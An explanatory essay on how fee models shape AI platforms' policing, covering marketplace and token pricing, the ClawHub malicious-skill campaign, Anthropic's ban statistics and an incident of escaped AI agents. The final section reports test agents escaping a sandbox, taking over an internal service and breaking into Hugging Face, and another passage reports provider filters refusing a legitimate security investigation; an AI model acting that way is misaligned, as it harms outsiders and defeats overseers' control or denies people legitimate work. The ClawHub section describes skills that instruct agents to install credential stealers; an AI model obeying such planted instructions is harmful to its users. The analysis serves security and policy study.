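# When platforms hosting AI agents profit from volume rather than outcomes

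## How platforms that host AI agents earn money and why they police

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal on someone's behalf by taking actions of its own, such as searching the web, writing and running programs, sending messages or spending money. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, describe agents as systems that "perceive, reason, and act" for a principal, the person or firm that deploys them. Most principals buy or rent an agent, or the model underneath it, through a platform. A platform is a business that others use to offer or run AI agents, and it usually charges a fee.

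Some agents break the platform's rules or harm someone. The operator may have built the agent for fraud, an attacker may have taken it over, or the agent itself may be faulty. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare this last problem to an incomplete contract: designers cannot specify the right action for every situation, so they cannot be sure what goal their training has produced. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

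A platform can often act against an agent because it controls the agent's account or listing. Policing here means setting rules, detecting breaches and imposing consequences such as removal, fines or refunds. This costs money, and removing a busy agent also ends the fees it brings in. Whether a platform has reason to police therefore depends a good deal on how it earns money.

### Three kinds of host and what they charge

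A marketplace lets outside sellers offer agents to buyers and takes a cut of each sale. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs one with a category for AI agents and tools. Its cut depends on how the seller delivers the software, and there is no separate rate for agents. On public offers, AWS takes 3% of the contract value for software that the buyer uses over the internet as a service, and 20% for software delivered as a container, a packaged program that the buyer runs. On privately negotiated contracts, it takes 1.5% to 3%, with the lowest rates for renewals and for deals of $10 million or more.

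An API provider sells access to its AI model over the internet, and developers use that model to build their agents. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about four characters long in English. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's price as $8 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $40 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra on requests of ordinary length.

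An agent platform also runs the agent itself, supplying the computers and the software around the model. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists one such service, Claude Managed Agents, at $0.08 per hour of running time on top of the usual token charges. Its worked example is a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The tokens cost $0.625 and the running time $0.08, so tokens still make up nearly nine-tenths of the $0.705 total. Anthropic doesn't charge for running time while the agent waits for a person, but it charges the same hourly rate whether the agent is doing useful work or looping uselessly.

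### Types of fee

Token charges, percentage cuts and per-transaction charges are all volume fees, which grow with use or sales whether the result is good or harmful. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists credits for the company's business agents at $500 per 100,000, and Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) sets a standard agent action at 20 credits, or $0.10. Salesforce also sells agent use at $2 per conversation, or by subscription at $125 per user per month. Under a subscription, each additional action uses computing power but earns the platform nothing more. The revenue the platform risks by removing an agent is then the customer's renewal.

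A few companies charge by successful outcome. Intercom charges $0.99 for each "resolution" by its customer-service agent, Fin. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a conversation counts as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for help, and it doesn't charge when Fin detects frustration and hands over to a person. But a conversation still counts as resolved if a frustrated customer just leaves or a customer believes a wrong answer. Because the fee is based on a proxy for success, harm that nobody reports doesn't reduce it.

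| Type of fee | Example | What the platform earns when the agent does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | Anthropic: $8 per million input and $40 per million output tokens | The same as for harmless text of equal length |
| Per transaction | Salesforce: 20 credits, or $0.10, per standard action | The same as for a harmless action |
| Share of sales | AWS: 3% or 20% of contract value on public offers | The usual percentage of whatever the buyer paid |
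| Subscription | Salesforce: $125 per user per month | The same until the customer cancels |
| Successful outcome | Intercom's Fin: $0.99 per resolution | Nothing if the customer asks for more help, otherwise the full fee |

These schedules may not last. Shahidi and colleagues expect that prices could rise with the stakes of the task where more computing power improves an agent's performance. Where extra computing power stops helping, they think agents may become free to users and funded by advertising, as web search is.

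### When removal pays

A simple inequality puts fee and harm side by side. It is an illustration, and its numbers describe no actual company. A platform that cares only about profit removes an agent when

n·q·s·h > n·f + k

Here n is the number of transactions the agent would carry out if it stayed, q is the chance that each one is harmful, and h is the size of the harm in dollars. The share of harm borne, s, is the fraction that falls on the platform in any form. On the right, f is the fee per transaction and k is the cost of detecting and removing the agent. The left side is the loss that removal avoids, and the right side is the total cost of removal.

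If a platform earns a $0.30 fee per transaction, each transaction has a one-in-ten chance of causing $20 of harm, and k is close to zero, the average harm is $2.00 per transaction. If the platform bears 5% of the harm, it expects to lose $0.10 per transaction, less than the $0.30 it earns, so it keeps the agent. If it bears 20%, it expects to lose $0.40, so it removes the agent. The tipping point is 15%. Across 1,000 transactions at the 5% share, the platform collects $300 and bears an average of $100 in harm, while other people bear $1,900.

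The cost k matters most for small agents. Suppose an investigation costs $50. Spread over 10,000 transactions, that is half a cent each, and the tipping point barely moves. For an agent with only 100 transactions, it is $0.50 each, and the platform would have to bear 40% of the harm before removal paid. Many small bad agents can therefore survive on a platform that quickly removes large ones. Removal may also be temporary, since Shahidi and colleagues point out that a banned person can open new accounts. If the operator returns after a gap in which the agent would have made 100 transactions, the $50 is spread over only those 100. They discuss systems that tie each account to one unique human, such as the World Foundation's iris scans, but note that these need mass adoption to make much difference.

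The relevant fee is the amount the platform loses by removing an agent, which can be less than the listed price. If computing costs $0.20 of the $0.30, the platform loses only $0.10 and the tipping point drops to 5%. The tipping point also drops if users switch to another agent on the same platform, because the platform then earns a fee on the replacement.

The type of fee also shifts the balance, sometimes by a lot. A 3% cut of a $10 sale is $0.30, as in the example. A 20% cut is $2.00, which equals the entire expected harm, so the platform would not gain by removing the agent even if it bore all the harm. Charging by outcome has little effect in the 3% case because the fee is small compared with the harm. Even if the platform lost its fee in every harmful case, its average revenue would fall only from $0.30 to $0.27, and the tipping point from 15% to 13.5%.

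Society's condition for removing the agent is different:

n·q·h > n·b + k

Whether the agent should stay now depends on all the harm it does, whoever bears it, and on b, which here is the value a transaction creates for users, net of the cost of providing it. The fee doesn't count because it only moves money from one party to another. If the agent creates $1 of value per transaction and does $2 of harm on average, it should be removed, but a platform that bears 5% of the harm keeps it. If it creates $3 of value for the same harm, it should stay, but a platform that bears 20% removes it. A profit-seeking platform can therefore keep agents it should remove or remove agents it should keep, and making it bear more of the harm doesn't always improve its decisions.

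When k is near zero, the two conditions agree for every agent if s equals f/b, meaning the platform bears the same fraction of the harm as it collects of the value. A platform that earns $0.30 on a transaction worth $1 should therefore bear 30% of the harm. If it bears 20%, it tolerates agents that do up to $1.50 of expected harm per transaction, and if it bears 5%, up to $6.

### How harm comes back to the platform

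The share s bundles together several routes, and each has its own leaks.

Of these pressures, only the loss of users works without a court or official. Suppose a harmed user would have made 20 more transactions, each earning the platform $0.30, for a total of $6. If one in six harmed users leaves, the platform loses an average of $1 per harmful transaction, or 5% of the $20 harm. To reach the 15% tipping point, half of the harmed users would have to leave. That many are unlikely to, because they must first notice the harm, trace it to the agent and blame the platform for hosting it, and they need somewhere else to go.

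Refunds shift users' losses to the platform more directly, but only up to the amount refunded. A platform that refunds its own $0.30 fee covers 1.5% of a $20 loss. A promise to cover the full loss would push s, the share of the loss the platform bears, close to 100% for every user who files a claim, but the platform would have to decide which claims to believe.

Liability means that a court makes the platform pay compensation, and legal economists have theories about when it should. When a platform estimates what it may have to pay, it discounts for the victims who never sue. Few people go to court over $20, though group claims can bring more of these small losses to court.

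Regulators can set penalties unrelated to any one victim's loss, which makes up for some of the cases that never surface. But the expected penalty is often still small. Suppose an agent does $20,000 of harm over 10,000 transactions, and the platform faces a 1% chance of a $50,000 fine for that harm. The expected fine is $500, which adds only 2.5 percentage points to s, although the fine is two and a half times the total harm. The expected fine depends as much on how often the regulator catches the platform as on the size of the penalty.

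### Users, who can leave, and outsiders, who cannot

How much departing users contribute to s depends on who is harmed. A buyer whose shopping agent orders the wrong goods can close their account. Someone who receives a fraudulent message from an agent has no account to close, and the operator who sent it is a customer of the platform who may be satisfied and plan to send more. Unless publicity drives users away, departures contribute almost nothing to s when outsiders are harmed, so s has to come from courts, regulators or voluntary compensation.

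Agents can harm outsiders without any fraud. Shahidi and colleagues describe job seekers whose agents send out tailored applications in bulk. Each applicant acts sensibly, but the volume of applications raises employers' sorting costs and hides the best candidates. These employers are outsiders to the API provider, which earned a token fee on every letter its model wrote. Website owners are in a similar position, since they pay to serve the traffic that browsing agents generate. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, introduced a feature that lets site owners charge automated visitors for access. Sites can see and count these visits, but deception is harder to measure and charge for.

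The platform's incentives also depend on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring to a platform from agents that the platform provides. When users bring their own, the platform saves computing costs and has less liability, but it also learns less about how people use the agents. In the inequality, s falls and k probably rises, and both changes make removal less likely. A platform that provides the agent has more information and more liability, but it can also steer users towards whatever earns it the most.

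### How the type of fee changes the rules

The inequality covers one agent at a time, with the platform's rules fixed. In *Platform Governance*, the economist Tat-How Teh (2022) models how marketplaces such as Amazon or Airbnb choose their rules. In this model, a rule affects both the value V that a buyer gets from visiting the marketplace and the markup M that sellers can add to their costs. Buyers come if V minus the price exceeds their cost of visiting. The platform announces its rules and fees, buyers and sellers decide whether to join, and then they trade.

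With a fixed fee per transaction, the platform's profit is the fee times the number of transactions. It therefore picks the rules that bring in the most buyers, which means making V − M as large as possible. With a percentage fee r, profit is r times sales revenue, and if c is a seller's cost per unit, this splits into two parts:

profit = r × [M × transactions + c/(1 − r) × transactions]

The M term moves with sellers' profits, while the c term depends only on volume. When sellers' costs are low, the M term dominates and the platform gains from rules that protect high markups. When their costs are high, the platform behaves much as if it charged per transaction. Teh sorts business models by whether they align the platform's interests with volume or with sellers. Per-transaction fees, advertising, buyer subscriptions and percentage fees with high seller costs align them with volume. Listing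 fees, percentage fees with low seller costs, and combinations of a listing fee with a transaction fee align them with sellers.

The case closest to policing is a minimum quality standard. Buyers pay to inspect sellers one at a time, and some products turn out to be defective. If an inspection costs $1 and half of the products work, finding a working one costs $2 on average; if 80% work, it costs $1.25. A lax standard therefore makes searching more expensive, so buyers settle sooner and sellers can charge more. A platform aligned with volume wants a strict standard, while one aligned with sellers may prefer a lax one because it shares in the higher prices. Teh's example is Steam, a computer game store that takes 30% of sales. An extra copy of a game costs its developer almost nothing, and press reports described Steam as reluctant to adopt cheap measures that would have raised average quality.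 This fits the model but doesn't test it, since Steam may have had other reasons. The result also depends on the platform's percentage being fixed. If the platform can adjust it freely, it no longer needs high markups to make money, and the distortion disappears.

Unlike games, agents have costs per sale well above zero, because the seller has to pay for tokens. An hour of an agent's work costs perhaps $0.60 or $0.70 at the rates in Anthropic's example. A percentage fee on agents is therefore probably closer to a fee on volume than Steam's is.

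In Teh's model, bad sellers drive buyers away, so a platform paid by volume has good reason to keep them out. But buyers in the model know how strict the platform's standard is and consider it when deciding whether to visit. Where buyers cannot tell a strict platform from a lax one, strictness brings in no extra volume. The basic model also assumes that implementing rules costs nothing. When Teh adds a cost, the platform pays all of it and captures only part of the benefit, which pulls it towards rules that create less value for buyers. Welfare in the model is the combined gains of the platform, sellers and buyers. It excludes outsiders, so a marketplace could score well even if its agents defrauded people outside it.

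Volume fees can reduce welfare even among buyers and sellers. In one numerical example, a platform chooses how much weight, from 0 to 1, its recommendations give to a product's fit with the buyer. A weight of 0.4 maximizes welfare, but a platform that charges a per-transaction fee chooses 0, because ignoring fit forces sellers to compete on price. The low prices bring in buyers, many of whom end up with the wrong product.

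### Why exchanges are a useful comparison

Financial exchanges faced the same conflict long before AI agents existed. For most of their history, many were mutual exchanges, owned by the brokers and dealers who traded on them. Demutualization converts such an exchange into a company that shareholders own and managers run for profit. The exchange still has to catch manipulators and cheats, some of whom bring it a great deal of business, but shareholders rather than members now gain from that business. Because the market and the job of policing it carry over, comparing enforcement before and after the change offers evidence about the profit motive that AI platforms are still too new to provide. Economists have also modelled how the two kinds of owner would differ.

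Many exchanges are also self-regulatory organizations (SROs), which are private bodies that write and enforce rules for their own members or market. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry funds, does this for brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises both FINRA and the exchanges. Like an AI platform, an SRO gets its income from the businesses it is supposed to discipline. A public agency can usually inspect, overrule, punish or replace an SRO, and the record of SROs helps show how much of their enforcement depends on that agency.

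## Malicious extensions on ClawHub, a marketplace for AI agents

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps. Peter Steinberger created it, and it went viral in early 2026. Users extend it by installing skills, small packages that let the agent do a new task, and most users find them on ClawHub, the project's public registry. By late January, attackers were publishing skills there that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Security firms and academics have since examined the registry many times, so its operators' response is well documented. Because ClawHub charged no fees, it also shows how much can go wrong without them.

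### What an installed skill can do

A skill is mainly a file of written instructions, sometimes accompanied by scripts. The agent reads the file when a task calls for it and follows the instructions. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), from the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, explains that OpenClaw can run commands, change files and send data over the internet, so a bad skill can reach almost the entire computer unless the user isolates the agent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that nothing separates a skill's instructions from the agent's own authority. A malicious skill can therefore act through any account the agent is already logged into.

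Most skills seem to request extensive access. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched the text of 64,324 skills listed in June 2026 for signs of twelve kinds of sensitive access. They found signs of at least one kind in 85% of the skills, including running commands in 58% and using the network in 57%. A match only means that certain words appear in the skill, but the results suggest that honest and malicious skills often request the same kinds of access. A registry can't simply reject every skill that requests a lot of access.

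According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), a documentation page from 2 February, anyone could upload a skill if their account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was at least a week old. Any signed-in user could report a skill. The registry automatically hid skills with more than three reports from different users, and moderators could then restore or delete them or ban the publisher. The page also invited readers to help moderate by asking in the project's chat group.

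### Who found the malicious skills

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) dates 28 malicious skills to 27–29 January and a far larger batch to 31 January–2 February. The researchers found their first example within minutes, because many skills carried the harmful instruction in plain text in the opening paragraph. They eventually counted 386 malicious skills from seven accounts, one of which had published 354 of them and collected almost 7,000 downloads. The download figure may overstate the number of victims, since *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers inflated their download counts and ratings to appear above legitimate skills.

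For *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi checked every skill then on the registry. All but six of the malicious skills it found appeared to belong to a single campaign, which the report is named after. VirusTotal published a warning a day later, and Antiy CERT, a security-response team, added to the count that week. In April, researchers took a snapshot of the whole registry for *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), tested the suspicious skills and reviewed the results by hand.

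| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Skills examined | Malicious skills found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 2,857 | 341 (12%) |
| 3 February | OpenSourceMalware | – | 386 |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT | – | At least 1,184 |
| 16 February | Koi | More than 10,700 | 824 (under 8%) |
| 20 April | *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 627 (0.9%) |

Most of the February skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarizers. Their instructions were for the user or the agent to first install an extra program, which stole saved passwords, wallet data and the keys to online services.

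The counts don't all measure the same thing. *Technical Report* (2026) describes another scan of the registry, where researchers confirmed only 76 malicious skills by hand. They warned that the true number was higher because they hadn't had time to review everything their detectors flagged. They also counted each republished copy separately. The registry grew about 23-fold between the first count in the table and the last, while the number of malicious skills found less than doubled, so the fall from 12% to 0.9% doesn't prove that attackers gave up.

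Malicious skills remained available after they were discovered. OpenSourceMalware contacted the administrators and Steinberger several times and, after Steinberger replied publicly, concluded that the team was apparently not going to remove the skills. ClawHub did delete the largest publisher's account, but skills removed from the marketplace stayed in the project's public GitHub archive. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* reports that people were copying this archive for their own use and so received skills that ClawHub had already taken down.

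### What the operators changed

On 7 February, six days after Koi's disclosure, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published to ClawHub. The scan compares the package with known malware, and a language model then summarizes what the skill would do. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model classifies as benign, blocks downloads of those classified as malicious, and keeps suspicious ones available with a warning. It also rescans all active skills daily to catch any that have become malicious.

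According to the announcement, scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can tell an agent to do harm in plain language that matches no known virus. The project also appointed Jamieson O'Reilly, who had publicized some of the agent's security failings, as its lead security adviser. It later added its own scanner, ClawScan, and on 1 June announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA would help with screening.

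Other changes dealt with publishers. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. A publisher that crosses a threshold can receive an automatic warning with a deadline. If it is still over the threshold at the next scan after the deadline, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. Weaker signals don't trigger automatic action. Moderators can also hide a publisher's skills while they investigate, and banned publishers can appeal. Acting against accounts suits the pattern of February, when a few accounts published hundreds of skills each. However, the page sets no time limit for removing a harmful skill, gives no count of removals, and doesn't mention notifying people who have already installed one.

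### What later checks found

Most of the malicious skills had been removed by 15 July. Of the 627 in the April snapshot, only 23 were still identifiable in the registry, and ClawHub had labelled all 23 malicious or suspicious. No skills from the two biggest malicious publishers remained. But the April snapshot was taken ten weeks after scanning began, so hundreds of malicious skills had either gone undetected or stayed listed after being flagged.

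Unit 42 tracked individual skills and found five malicious ones that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Another security company had publicly exposed one in March, but it was still available in mid-May with a clean result from VirusTotal. Two others stole passwords using the same kind of fake installation step as the February campaign. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them.

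The other two were frauds that malware scanners aren't built to recognize. One posed as a financial adviser and steered users towards products that paid its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products by editing a list on another website, so a daily scan of the skill would have found nothing new. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token. Its operator bought in first at the lowest price and could then sell to outside buyers who mistook the agents' activity for real demand and may never have heard of OpenClaw.

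Xiong and Zhang tested the scanners more systematically. ClawHub displayed results from three scanners: VirusTotal, one based on a language model, and one that inspects files without running them. The three disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked, or 38%. To check the scanners' accuracy, two reviewers labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, VirusTotal 25% and the third scanner 22%. The reviewers thought about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged also needed a closer look. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills that matched an older archive exactly, so they may not hold for the whole registry. Needing a closer look is also a much lower bar than being malicious.

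In June the language-model scanner rated 22,862 of those skills suspicious and only one malicious, partly because the registry no longer included skills that ClawHub had removed as malicious. If every suspicious rating produced a warning, users would see warnings on more than a third of skills and might well learn to ignore them.

Malicious skills also appear outside ClawHub. In *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, Zahn describes a malicious skill that passed three security scans on another registry, skills.sh, and remained listed there. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on attackers who cloned existing skills and added the malicious code later. One family of these clones had 1.7 million downloads.

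### Why a free registry policed weakly

ClawHub charged nothing to publish or install extensions. OpenClaw's *ClawdHub* (2026), which uses the registry's earlier name, had already called it "a free service" on 9 January. Weak policing there therefore cannot be the result of volume fees. Even so, removing malicious extensions was not necessarily in ClawHub's interest, because a platform that bears almost none of the harm saves effort by not looking for it.

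Open publishing explains how the attackers got in. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that each attempt took them only the time to prepare a package, and that without identity checks ClawHub couldn't tell their accounts from those of honest newcomers. A one-week waiting period does little against someone who can open accounts in advance. But open publishing doesn't explain why the skills stayed up. Of the 386 skills OpenSourceMalware found, 354 were under one account, so a single ban would have dealt with nine-tenths of them.

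A shortage of people explains more of the delay. User reports could not keep up with bulk uploads. ClawHub hid a skill only after four reports, and each user could have only 20 active reports, so hiding 354 skills through reports alone would have taken at least 71 users. Few users were that engaged. In June, 78% of listed skills had neither a star nor a comment.

Staff could not have read every skill either. Xiong and Zhang's June snapshot includes 26,229 skills created in March. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 4,370 hours, or a month's full-time work for 27 people. But a lack of staff can't be the whole explanation, because automated scanning was available. On 2 February, VirusTotal offered to build its scanner into ClawHub, and the two announced the partnership five days later. The scanner did not need thousands of malicious-skill reports to work, but ClawHub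 adopted it only after a public scandal.

A race for growth is harder to prove. More skills make the agent more useful, and the one-week rule was meant to slow abuse "without blocking legitimate contributors", according to OpenClaw's documentation. By mid-April, OpenClaw's main GitHub page had about 359,000 stars, the site's measure of popularity. Popularity can matter to a free project much as revenue matters to a business, and each barrier to publishing puts some contributors off. But this is only a plausible motive. The project had also changed its name twice in about a month, and disorganization would produce much the same result.

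The operators acted because of publicity, most of which came from security companies with products to promote. Koi used its report to introduce a tool for checking skills, and Unit 42's report recommends Palo Alto Networks products. Outside firms that profit from finding threats can make up for a platform's lack of effort, but they also benefit when the threat looks large. They have less reason to look for quiet frauds that their products wouldn't stop.

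AWS takes a cut of each sale, so it loses revenue when it removes a popular seller, whereas ClawHub had no such revenue to lose when it removed a popular skill. But a store that handles payments can also hold back a seller's earnings, refund buyers and recognize a banned seller by their bank account, none of which ClawHub could do. These tools are less effective against a thief who lists a product for free. They also make it hard to isolate the effect of fees by comparing free registries with paid stores. If the paid stores had fewer malicious listings, the reason could be that they know who their sellers are.

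### A proposal for minimum duties

A month after the February campaign, Tech Policy Press published *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026), which proposes rules for any marketplace that distributes such extensions. Bouzoukas, a technologist who works on platform governance, describes a hypothetical small finance team that installs an extension to reconcile invoices. A week later, the team learns that a confidential attachment has gone to an outsider, and nobody can determine which extension sent it. Bouzoukas argues that a marketplace should be able to tell from its own records what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped.

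Six duties follow. The marketplace would have to:

- verify each publisher and track changes between versions
- state in plain language what an extension can access, and grant only what it needs
- restrict risky actions by default
- give users a readable history of what the extension did
- be able to disable an extension quickly, so that it really stops running
- remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify affected users

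Marketplaces would also publish the share of extensions with verified publishers and clear access statements, and how long they typically take to disable an extension and to remove it once they deem it malicious. Independent reviewers could check both figures against the underlying records. Bouzoukas suggests that consumer-protection agencies could enforce some of the duties and that governments could require others when they buy software. Compliance could turn into an expensive certificate that keeps small marketplaces out, but Bouzoukas thinks the duties are basic enough for small operators to meet.

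Several of these duties would change a marketplace's incentives. Verified identities make a ban harder to evade, so each removal is more effective. Good records make investigations easier and give harmed users evidence for court. Users who receive notices learn whom to blame, and some will leave. Published figures could matter most, because a marketplace paid by volume gains from being strict only if users can see that it is, as they can in Teh's model.

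However, the duties don't remove the fee or make the marketplace pay for any harm. In the earlier example, removing the agent was profitable only once the platform bore 15% of the harm. If notices doubled the share of harmed users who leave, from one in six to one in three, the platform would bear 10% of the harm instead of 5% and would still keep the agent. The people who bought the fraudulent token wouldn't receive a notice, because they had never installed the skill.

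The removal figure also has a gap, because it measures time from when the marketplace itself deems an extension malicious. The skill exposed in March and still available in May would not have counted as a slow removal, since ClawHub's own checks hadn't found it malicious. A marketplace could even improve its figure by taking longer to decide that an extension is malicious. Measuring from the first credible report would close most of this gap, though somebody would have to decide which reports are credible.

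Some duties are a poor fit for a registry like ClawHub. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, so ClawHub can inspect the file it distributes but not what the agent does with it. The agent software would have to record what ran, and sending that record to the marketplace would expose a lot about the user's private life and work. Disabling an extension may not be enough either. Unit 42 found that some of the early skills installed malware that kept running after the user removed the skill. A company that hosts the agents itself could keep these records and stop an agent far more easily.

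The record-keeping duties would probably be the easiest to enforce. To fine a marketplace for harm, a regulator has to prove what an extension did and how much damage it caused, whereas an inspector can show that records are missing just by asking for them. A marketplace that bears none of the harm would then still have reason to keep good records, but much less reason to search them for misbehaving agents that nobody has complained about.

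## Model providers that charge by the token

An API provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI can watch an agent much more closely than ClawHub could, because everything the agent sends to the model passes through the provider's computers. The provider can also cut off the account at any moment, though that ends the token fees. But it can read an email that an agent drafts without learning whether anyone lost money because of it. A single account may also belong to a developer whose product serves thousands of people, so a ban aimed at one fraudster can cut off everyone else.

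### From usage policy to public report

Anthropic can warn, suspend or terminate customers who break its usage policy, and it enforces its terms of service and list of supported countries the same way. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an outside reading of the rules, finds no promise that customers will get a warning or a chance to fix the problem before termination. It also finds that Anthropic may alter the model's output without telling the customer. Altering the output is a milder sanction than a ban, and the customer keeps paying.

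Identity checks are stricter for individuals than for developers. According to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), Anthropic planned to ask personal users for photo ID and a selfie from 8 July if it suspected abuse or underage use. The requirement doesn't cover corporate or API customers, including developers who build agents on the model. Anthropic presumably knows its large clients from contracts and invoices, but a small developer who pays by card could be almost as anonymous as a personal user.

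Providers can also restrict particular abilities to customers they trust. OpenAI runs a programme that gives security teams access to its models for defensive work, and teams must apply to join.

Providers then use software to look for violations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes automated detection and user reports for the consumer services that the EU law covers. User reports help little when an agent harms outsiders, who may not know which company's model wrote the message they received.

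Automated filters also block legitimate work. While investigating a break-in this July, the AI-hosting company Hugging Face tried to analyse the attacker's logs with leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. A provider with stricter filters can therefore lose honest customers as well as dishonest ones, and some of the honest ones may be trying to limit harm.

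People review some of what the software flags. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI sends conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others to human reviewers, who can alert the police if they see an imminent threat. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending one minute reviewing each ban would take more than 130 people working full shifts every day, so software probably decides most cases with little human involvement.

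Anthropic publishes its ban counts on a web page called the Transparency Hub. The table combines its August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions with appeal figures for 2026 reported by the Chinese news site ifeng.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
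| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in six months, and the success rate of appeals more than tripled. Anthropic may have been making more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more generous. About 96% of the banned accounts never appealed. If they were wrongly banned as often as the accounts that did appeal, Anthropic banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The true number is probably much lower, because someone who opens fake accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal.

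A higher count also does not prove that misuse grew. Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such cases rose from 613 in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second. For the first half, it described matching uploads against known images. By the second, it was also using classifiers, which can detect images that nobody has catalogued. Better detection could therefore explain at least some of the increase.

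The last step is to publish individual cases. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic presents these as its most notable and novel cases, not as typical misuse. It also shares intelligence with authorities and other companies when it considers this appropriate.

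One of the seven areas is illicit distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. The victim is Anthropic itself, so the share of harm borne in the earlier inequality is close to 100%, and even a provider that cared only about profit would have reason to stop distillers. Most victims of fraud are outsiders, so a provider's success against distillers is weak evidence of how hard it looks for fraudsters.

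### What the counts leave out

Anthropic's ban counts don't show how much misuse it missed. A provider could estimate this by checking how many conversations in a random sample break the rules, including those that its filters passed. Anthropic has done something similar for elections. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that requests violating its election rules made up about 0.002%. That is about five conversations, so the estimate is rough, and it also depends on how well the analysis detects violations. Still, it shows that a provider can measure how common misuse is, and a similar figure for fraud by API customers would be more informative than the number of bans.

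The counts also give a free throwaway account the same weight as a company spending millions of dollars. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason or type of customer, so outsiders can't check whether large customers get more warnings than small ones for the same conduct. A volume fee is likely to distort the policing of large customers most, because they bring in more revenue and cutting one off disrupts more honest users.

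Until recently, there was no public figure for the revenue at stake either. Anthropic gave one in its S-1, the document a US company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. The company estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026, and warned that tighter restrictions on them could slow its growth (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026).

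This is revenue Anthropic earned, not revenue it gave up by banning people. It may also overstate how much money came from harmful work, since a customer who breaks a rule once may spend the rest of its budget on ordinary tasks. But the share is large enough to matter. Suppose a provider takes in $100, including $6 from customers who break the rules, and spends $3 on computing to serve those customers. Removing all of them costs it the other $3 in lost margin. If they do $60 of harm, then even with free detection, the provider gains from removing them only if it bears more than 5% of that harm. A provider short of computing power would lose less, because it could sell the freed capacity to somebody else.

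In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the evaluation group METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. METR based this conclusion on examples that are missing from the public version.

### When the providers' own agents misbehaved

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no customer. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and was relying on a sealed test environment to contain the agents. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently because they had inferred that the test answers might be there.

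According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed in May that agents were using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service and shut it down. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

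The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, informed the police and published its disclosure on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from the start of the intrusion. By OpenAI's own dates, it noticed nothing wrong for eight of those days, then told Hugging Face within about a day of noticing. The delay therefore came mostly from slow detection, which is harder to excuse given the alert in June. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

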